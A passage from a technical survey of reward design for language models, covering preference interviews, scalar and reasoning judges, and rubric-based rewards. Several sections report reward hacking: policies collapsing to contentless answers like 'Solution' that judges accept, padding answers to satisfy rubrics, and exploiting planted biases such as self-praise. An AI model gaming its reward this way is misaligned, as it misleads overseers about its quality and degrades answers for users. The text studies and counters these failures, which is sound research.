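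The test of bad feedback was mild. In the example shown, the false comment was that the cooks had finished the task and had nothing to improve. The cooks then did slightly worse than with no feedback. That comment is useless, but unlike "ignore the onion", it does not push anyone towards a harmful goal. Wang and colleagues also prove that bad comments can cause only a limited loss, assuming the system can accurately measure performance on the original reward. A designer without a trustworthy task reward therefore lacks this guarantee. Gemini 1.5 Pro could not replace the human commentators, because the advice it generated from the same videos, such as "improve coordination", brought little benefit.

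### Interviewing the user

Corrections require a trained agent, but a system can ask people questions before any training starts. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes, giving each person either concrete cases to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open questions. GPT-4 then used the conversation to predict the person's answers to new cases.

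The 388 participants answered questions about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed, and two more groups in the article task labelled examples. Li and colleagues measured how much, and how quickly, each approach raised the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's real answers.

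Interviews did better than written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the result for the bread question was not statistically significant. People found interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less so. Interviews help partly because people overlook cases when they write rules. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

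None of this trained an agent. A designer could get a reward by putting the conversation into a judge's prompt, much as Kwon and colleagues did with a few marked negotiations. The designer would then need to test the judge on the agent's own behaviour.

### Choosing the most informative question

GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating what it still needed to know. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added that calculation in a system called OPEN. It keeps explicit probabilities over possible preferences and picks the question with the highest expected information:

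expected information = H(preferences now) − average H(preferences after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0.

In the cup task, suppose the user is equally likely to be careful, with a weight of 3 on levelness and 1 on speed, or hurried, with the weights the other way round. The arm can carry the cup level or tilted, and fast or slowly, and an option earns a feature's weight if it has that feature. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of each answer:

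| Question | Careful user picks the level cup | Hurried user picks the level cup | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level but slow, or tilted but fast? | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Level or tilted, both slow? | 95% | 73% | 0.07 bits |

After either answer to the first question, the system can identify the kind of user with 88% confidence, and 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain. Most people would choose the level cup in the second question, and that answer raises the probability of a careful user only from 50% to 57%. So asking people whether they mind spills is much less useful than asking what they would give up to avoid them.

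OPEN asks only questions of the first kind. GPT-4 names ten features of a subject and ranks their likely importance. OPEN then generates many imaginary users who weight these features differently, and finds the most informative choice between two options with two features each. GPT-4 turns that choice into an ordinary question with examples. After the person answers, OPEN gives more influence to the imaginary users who would probably have given that answer, and generates a new set similar to them.

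The test used news articles, with 39 to 48 people for each combination of methods. After answering questions for five minutes, each person chose between the articles in 15 new pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of any alternative. This was partly because OPEN asked better questions than GPT-4 chose by itself, and partly because it made better use of the answers, as GPT-4 predicted less well from the same conversations. Translating the features into ordinary language also helped, because participants who read the raw lists were confused and gave less useful answers.

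Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly, while the learned weights did better. This fits the speed and levelness example, where two users who both rank levelness first can still want different routes.

GPT-4's open questions drew out more information than either kind of paired question when GPT-4 made the predictions, but OPEN cannot use free-form answers. Newer language models may also be better at keeping track of what they have learned about a person, which would reduce OPEN's advantage. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) continues the research on such interviews.

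### Separating the user's preferences from the model's assumptions

One objection to all these methods is that the language model fills in whatever the person leaves out, so the result may look personal but mostly reflect the model's assumptions. OPEN's ten features are fixed, so a reader who cares about a different feature cannot express that preference. In the same study, a participant whom GPT-4 interviewed with open questions complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

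The simplest way to check how much a person's input helps is to remove it and see how much performance falls. Li and colleagues did this by measuring improvement over the predictions GPT-4 made before any questions, and ICPL's comparison with 30 programs generated without feedback serves the same purpose.

A stricter check is to replace the user's contribution with somebody else's. If a system predicts 75% of a user's choices from that user's answers and 72% from a stranger's, the user's own answers add only three percentage points. The random-picture test in the ELEMENTAL table is similar. The running robot and the robot hand kept most of their scores when GPT-4o saw pictures of unrelated behaviour, so the simulator's code and GPT-4o's general knowledge must have supplied most of the useful features. Only the cabinet task's score collapsed. The weights came from the real demonstrations in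 every case, so this test measures only the value of the pictures.

Averages can also hide poor results for people whom the assumptions don't fit. Most users want a cup to stand upright, so a system that always assumes this will score well with them. A study should therefore recruit some people with unusual wishes, such as storing cups upside down to keep out dust, and report their results separately.

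The questions might even change what people want. Li and colleagues found no overall difference between the test answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed and those of people who had written their own descriptions. But with 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, this comparison could miss a small shift, or shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. A more sensitive test would ask the same people to judge a few cases before and after the interview, especially if a second group judged the cases twice with no interview in between.

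## Using language models to judge the answers of language models

A person can spend a few minutes answering questions about what they want, but nobody can read all of the hundreds of thousands of answers that a language model may write during training. Another model usually has to judge them. The designer can use a judge that outputs a number immediately or one that writes out its reasoning first.

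### A number or a written verdict

InstructGPT used a scalar reward model. To make one, developers replace the last layer of a language model, which normally scores possible next tokens, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the model on preference labels using the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons. Scoring an answer takes one quick pass through the network. The reward model outputs no reasons for its score, and it always gives the same score to a given answer, so scoring it again adds no information.

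A generative reward model is a language model that retains the ability to generate text. It reads the question, one or more answers and some instructions, then writes an assessment that ends with a verdict. The designer can change the criteria by editing the instructions, and can use more computation on hard cases. The drawback is the computation needed to write the assessment, which may run to hundreds of tokens.

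*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between scalar and generative models with a word problem. A man replaces a $60 cable package with one streaming service at $10 and two more at $10 each, with 20% off the pair. A wrong solution overlooked the word "each" and charged $8 for the pair instead of $16. A scalar model gave this solution a 99.9% chance of being correct, while a generative model, which checked each step, gave it 0.15%.

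### Turning the verdict into a number

Reinforcement learning still needs a number. Zhang and colleagues end the assessment with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of the next token:

score = P("Yes" | question, answer, written assessment)

A single assessment may contain a slip, so they sample 32 assessments and average the scores. With four samples, the calculation might be:

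(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.70

The third assessment alone would have rejected the answer.

A program can also extract a score from the text the judge writes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, and adds up the scores from several samples. Adding samples also makes the scale finer. For example, if three samples score one answer 7, 8 and 7 and another 7, 7 and 6, the answers tie on the first sample, but their totals are 22 and 20.

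Some judges only pick the better of two answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes how to get a reward from such a judge for each of eight answers to the same question. Each answer is compared with four others chosen at random, and the Elo method turns the wins and losses into ratings. This takes 32 comparisons per question. If only the best answer is needed, a knockout tournament can find it in seven comparisons.

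### Training a judge to reason

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers by imitation:

1. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems.
2. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote a step-by-step check of each solution, with a correct solution beside it to make mistakes easier to find.
3. They discarded every check that reached the wrong verdict.
4. A smaller model learned to write the remaining checks without seeing the correct solution.

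When this judge picked the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The generative verifiers also beat scalar verifiers trained to classify solutions as right or wrong.

In 2025, several groups began training judges with reinforcement learning. The judge reads two answers, writes its reasoning and picks one. It earns 1 if its choice matches an existing preference label and −1 if not. This strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right choice, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

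*Reward Reasoning Model* applied this to models that could already reason at length, using about 420,000 pairs. Some labels came from existing preference data, some from GPT-4o, and some from a program that checked final answers. The team also trained a control on the same data that gave its verdict without reasoning. These are the accuracies of the 32-billion-parameter versions on RewardBench, a widely used test in which a judge has to pick the better answer:

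| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Writing out the reasoning helped greatly with maths and code, where a judge can find a definite mistake. It made the judge slightly worse at choosing between conversational answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RM-R1* that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full ability of an ordinary chat model, so they first trained it to imitate about 8,700 assessments in which a stronger model explained why the labelled answer was better. Their judge also classifies each question by type. It solves maths and coding problems itself before evaluating the answers, and for conversations it writes weighted criteria suited to the question.

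Judges seem to do better on matters of preference when they cover many criteria, and on matters of correctness when they solve the problem first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained judges of each kind and compared them with a judge trained on ordinary assessments. Covering many criteria raised accuracy on preference by 1.1 points and lowered it on correctness by 2.0. Solving the problem first lowered accuracy on preference by 2.3 points and raised it on correctness by 0.6. Their final judge, Mix-GRM, learned both styles and improved on both kinds of question.

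DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each question, such as what a good answer must contain. In a pilot test, writing principles first did not improve GPT-4o's judgements (75.9% correct, compared with 76.1% without), but using only principles that had led to correct verdicts raised its accuracy to 77.8%. Gemma 2, a weaker model, gained more from the filtered principles, rising from 59.1% to 68.0%. Writing good principles is therefore the difficult part, and Liu and colleagues trained the judge to do it in two stages. They first trained it to imitate its own successful assessments, leaving out questions it always got right. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it when it gave the best answer the highest score, which discourages principles that lead to wrong verdicts.

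Without the principles, average accuracy across several benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Taking 32 samples instead of one raised average accuracy from 67.9% to 71.0%. It reached 72.8% when a separate scalar model, as large as the judge, discarded the half of the samples that looked least reliable.

A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by luck, so rewarding only the verdict reinforces bad reasoning along with good. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasoning, so the judge needs both to earn a high reward. This produced better judges than rewarding the verdict alone. Rewarding only the reasoning failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted what it had just written. *Judging the Justification* (2026) addresses the same problem by supervising the justification in a different way.

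### How the two kinds compare in 2026

RewardBench is fairly easy for current judges. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style, and JudgeBench asks which answer is objectively correct on hard problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, compare many judges on all three:

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
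|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Generative | 88.5 | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | – |
| F/S-RM 8B, always reasoning | Generative | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| F/S-RM 8B, never reasoning | Quick verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, roughly matches the best reasoning judge, F/S-RM, averaging 83.2 to its 84.2 and scoring higher on two of the three tests. Both use an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but Skywork's developers trained theirs on 20 million labels, while Wu and colleagues trained F/S-RM on 20,000 examples. Reasoning seems to let a judge perform well with far fewer labels, so someone who already has the labels and needs millions of fast judgements may not need it. In the last two rows, which compare a single model with and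 without reasoning, reasoning adds about 7 points on average.

Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, on compatible data. Its average score was close to DeepSeek-GRM's (68.6 against 69.9), but it was 7 points better at recognising verifiably correct answers and 11 points worse on RMB, another preference benchmark. Designers should therefore look at the results for tasks like their own as well as the average.

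RewardBench scores are a particularly poor guide to how well a judge chooses among many answers. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B scored 94.3 on RewardBench and the reasoning judge scored 91.2. But when each had to pick a correct solution from 32 attempts at each competition maths problem, the scalar model succeeded 56.3% of the time and the reasoning judge 89.8%.

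Large general models may be better judges than any of these specialists. In the Mix-GRM comparison, which averages five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are not specialist reward models, scored 86.4 and 87.2. Mix-GRM scored 79.4, and an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 76.5, higher than all six previously published generative judges in the table. A small trained judge is therefore attractive mainly because it is cheap to run. Whether its benchmark score predicts good training results is a separate question.

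### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is doubtful

On RM-Bench, Wu and colleagues found that reasoning judges did better than scalar ones on hard cases but worse on easy ones. Their F/S-RM therefore first gives a quick verdict by predicting a single token, A or B. It goes on to reason only if that prediction looks uncertain, meaning that A and B have similar probabilities and other tokens also have noticeable probability.

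The combined judge scored 84.3 on average, almost the same as a judge that always reasons, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where most cases are hard, so a designer who wants to judge difficult maths should expect little reduction in token use.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, measure a model's uncertainty by how much its quick responses agree. Their system, E-GRM, generates several quick responses with different sampling settings and accepts the most common one if at least 80% agree. With ten responses, it would accept the majority answer in an 8–2 split but use long reasoning for a 7–3 split. About 58% of the benchmark cases did not need long reasoning. The total saving is smaller than 58% because the quick responses also take compute. Agreement also doesn't prove correctness, since a bias that affects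 every response can produce a unanimous wrong verdict.

Another design, the Uncertainty-Router, is a baseline in Wu and colleagues' comparison. It sends a case to the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only when a small reward model's score is uncertain. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two kinds of model more closely. Its model, LatentRM, writes reasoning and then outputs an ordinary scalar reward, and training favours reasoning that makes this score more accurate. LatentRM did better than scalar, generative and hybrid models, though it must write its reasoning before giving a score.

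### When one model both answers and judges

All these judges stay fixed while the policy improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove that limit by using one model for both jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, and then repeated this loop:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
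2. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the system averages the scores.
3. The highest and lowest answers form a preference pair. The system drops the pair if their scores are equal.
4. The model trains on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging |
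|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge although the loop gave it no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that following instructions better in general also helped it follow the judging instructions.

The gain in answers is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 decided which answers won and the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Language models tend to favour long answers when judging, so some of the gain may be due to padding. In a small blind test, members of the team also preferred the later models' answers, which suggests that the improvement was partly real, although people can favour length too.

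Self-training hardly improved mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on a set of grade-school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. A model that cannot solve a problem is poorly equipped to detect errors in its own solution, so self-training mostly helps it make better use of the knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

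The loop can also stall when the judge stops improving. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the answers then become too good for the judge's feedback to improve them, and the model starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. The scoring scale makes this worse because few useful pairs remain once nearly every answer gets a 4. In a later method, Meta-Rewarding, the same model answers, judges the answers, and compares its own judgements, and it is trained on the better judgements. This keeps the judge improving for longer, but every signal still comes from one model, so nothing corrects an error that it makes in all three tasks.

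### Length, position and a judge's own style

An answer's length can sway a language model's verdict without making the answer better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also lists position bias, where the order of the answers affects the choice, and self-preference, where a judge favours text like its own.

Position bias is the easiest to correct. If a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, averaging the two to get 65% removes most of the effect. Yuan and colleagues ran each comparison in their evaluation in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before every sample, which requires no extra samples when they already take many.

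Self-preference matters most when answers come from different models. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and judges all four candidates, so a general bias toward its own text doesn't favor any one of them. The model may still prefer the candidate most typical of its style, which would make its answers more alike from round to round.

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more than any of these. Yuan and colleagues gave the same model two prompts, each with a five-point scale. The model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it added a point for each quality the answer had, and on 26.6% when it chose one of five described levels of quality.

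### Answers that contain nothing

Language model judges can accept answers with no content, even when they can see the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5 72B, received each question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and output whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," and the judge kept accepting them.

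Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. Every acceptance was a false positive reward. The right-hand column gives the worst combination of response and question set for each judge:

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
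| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5 7B trained to check answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B (the same, with the remedy) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These rates explain why training can collapse. If a judge accepts "Solution" 67% of the time, a policy that can solve only 40% of the problems gets more reward by writing "Solution" than by trying to solve them. If the judge accepts it only 15% of the time, trying gets more reward unless the problems are very hard. The judges in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but anyone can run the same test in minutes before training.

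To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues added examples of the failure to the judge's training data. They took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences NO and trained the judge on the combined data, which contained none of the ten test responses.

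Multi-sub RM is the fair comparison because ordinary training in checking answers had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples reduced it further to 0.1%, and reduced the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the added examples were all openings, so the result doesn't show that the judge can resist empty phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the work.

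Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably reduce false acceptances. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five samples, the rate fell from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better for maths. The larger model then accepted none of the empty responses to grade-school problems, compared with 88% before. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it and then confuses its own solution with the response. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

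A designer can also have a program reject any response without a final answer before the judge sees it. This stops the crudest cases, though a policy could still learn to add an arbitrary answer. Two other warning signs from the collapsed run are easy to monitor: a sudden, large drop in response length and a sharp rise in the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

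## Using written rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, the judge marks each weighted criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. The marks show what the judge rewarded and what it overlooked, which a single overall score does not. Constitutional AI, a forerunner from 2022, applied one fixed set of principles to every question, but most current methods write a separate rubric for each question.

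### From marks to a reward

One training question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. A short rubric for this question might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
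|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose should be only a partial correction | 3 |
| Invents details about the patient | −2 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks like this:

reward = (positive weights of criteria met + sizes of negative weights whose fault is absent) / sum of the sizes of all weights

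A rubric might give 5 points for recommending the right dose, 3 for explaining it, and 2 for not inventing details about the patient. An answer that recommends the right dose but explains nothing and invents nothing earns (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. If it invents details, it earns 5/10 = 0.5. An empty answer earns 0.2 because it invents nothing. This does little harm when training compares answers to the same question, because every answer can earn the same 0.2.

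The wording of a criterion has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues word criteria about faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them positive weights. But one of their published examples describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. If that criterion had a positive weight, a judge that applied it literally would reward answers for leaving the risks out.

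Rubric scores contain more information than preference labels. Two answers' scores show which answer is better, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference label does not show which criteria either answer met.

### Gains over a single score

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, working from reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B, using GPT-4o mini to judge its answers against the rubrics. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled 16 answers to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

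Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10 worked better overall than the weighted sum. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, it brought relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have kept that advantage in the test. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its answers are fixed.

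A smaller experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
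| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. Rubrics should therefore yield a smaller gain than 31% for someone who already has good reference answers. The choice of criteria seems to matter more than their exact weights. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

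*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies written rubrics to instruction following. Small models answer each instruction with varying success, and Qwen2.5 72B uses their answers to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scores new answers on every item, and a short program also checks exact rules, such as using the letter R three times. The weighted scores determine which of two answers is better, and the policy is trained on these pairs with DPO.

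| Feedback used to train Qwen2.5 7B | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork 27B, a scalar reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only type of feedback that improved results on all five benchmarks in the study. But the paper's title overstates its results, since the scalar model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation. Grading was also slow, taking about four days on eight graphics cards with 25 sampled scores per item. Using five samples kept most of the benefit and took less than half the time.

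In early experiments, some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied the checklists. The team fixed this by adding one item to every checklist, which required the response to address the request directly and without padding.

Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. Rewarding a correct final answer to a maths problem also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning.

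### Training under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI investigated how much of a rising rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

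Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They measured how much of this new credit was wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three graders reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three graders reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

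| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the graders' majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the graders' majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Part of the rise under the weak judge may be arithmetic, because random mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. But other evidence also points to exploitation. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the graders' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded for this study, the medical policy trained under the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the policy kept its gain and finished at 0.316. More capable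 policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

The strong judge's rate of 15–21% is harder to interpret because some of it may be the graders' errors. Requiring all three graders to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious, but the graders make mistakes too. On other answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' marks about as well as the three graders did.

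The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the bicarbonate question:

| Judging error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a period, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the risk of a full dose, and the answer only advises caution |
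| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for 150 units, and the answer discusses bicarbonate treatment in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items is an obvious precaution, since it prevents a judge from accepting a whole criterion when only part of it is met.

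### When the rubric is incomplete

Even perfect marking does not fix a rubric that omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the original model's. The three graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

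The graders without the rubric also scored separate qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length.

The rubrics probably caused this, because about 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement a bad one might add. A policy can therefore increase its reward by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained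 more incorrect claims.

This explanation rests on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it directly by training on rubrics with a different balance, and they did only one training run for each combination of subject and judge. The grading instructions may also have increased the original model's majority. When grading without the rubric, graders were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Still, a preference that reverses when the rubric is removed is a good reason to have someone compare a few dozen answers without it.

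### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive graders, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric

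If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely, when it sees only the question, to write the answers it would write if it could also see the rubric. Those answers are a good target. In medicine, even the untrained model earned about 75% of the rubric's weight from the graders when it could read the criteria, far more than any trained version earned without them.

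The gap kept closing until the end of training under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it stopped closing or widened again midway, within 100 steps of the peak in the graders' scores. The weak judge's own scores did not indicate this peak. Using the gap to decide when to stop training had a modest practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it lost at most 0.13% of the graders' best score, while stopping when the training judge's scores peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

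The signal also depends on the rubric, so it cannot show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving even as graders without the rubric judged the policy's answers to be getting worse.

### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

A real judge has several biases at once, such as favoring long answers or confident language, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored answers against the rubric, and a second added a 0.5 bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3 4B with each bonus on medical questions and on an instruction-following dataset.

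The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began as early as step 68 (blessings in medical answers) and as late as step 478 (self-praise when following instructions). Within each dataset, it began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. This is awkward for designers because the biases a policy finds first may be the ones that look most like quality.

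A bonus for self-praise could severely damage the policy. Training with the bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that reads the training log, compares early and late answers, and estimates when exploitation began. Its best version found all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, since self-praise or a repeated phrase can look normal without earlier answers for comparison. None of these tests combined several biases, as a real judge's scoring would.

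### Attacking a rubric before training

A designer can look for gaps in a rubric before a policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this search with a system called RubricArmor:

1. A language model writes a rubric for the question.
2. An attacker writes a bad answer that should still get full marks.
3. The judge checks that the answer does get full marks, and a separate model confirms that it has a serious defect.
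4. A repair model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria survive.
5. The attack starts again on the new rubric, for up to seven rounds.

In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a criterion for this error.

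Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers on nine sets of questions. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

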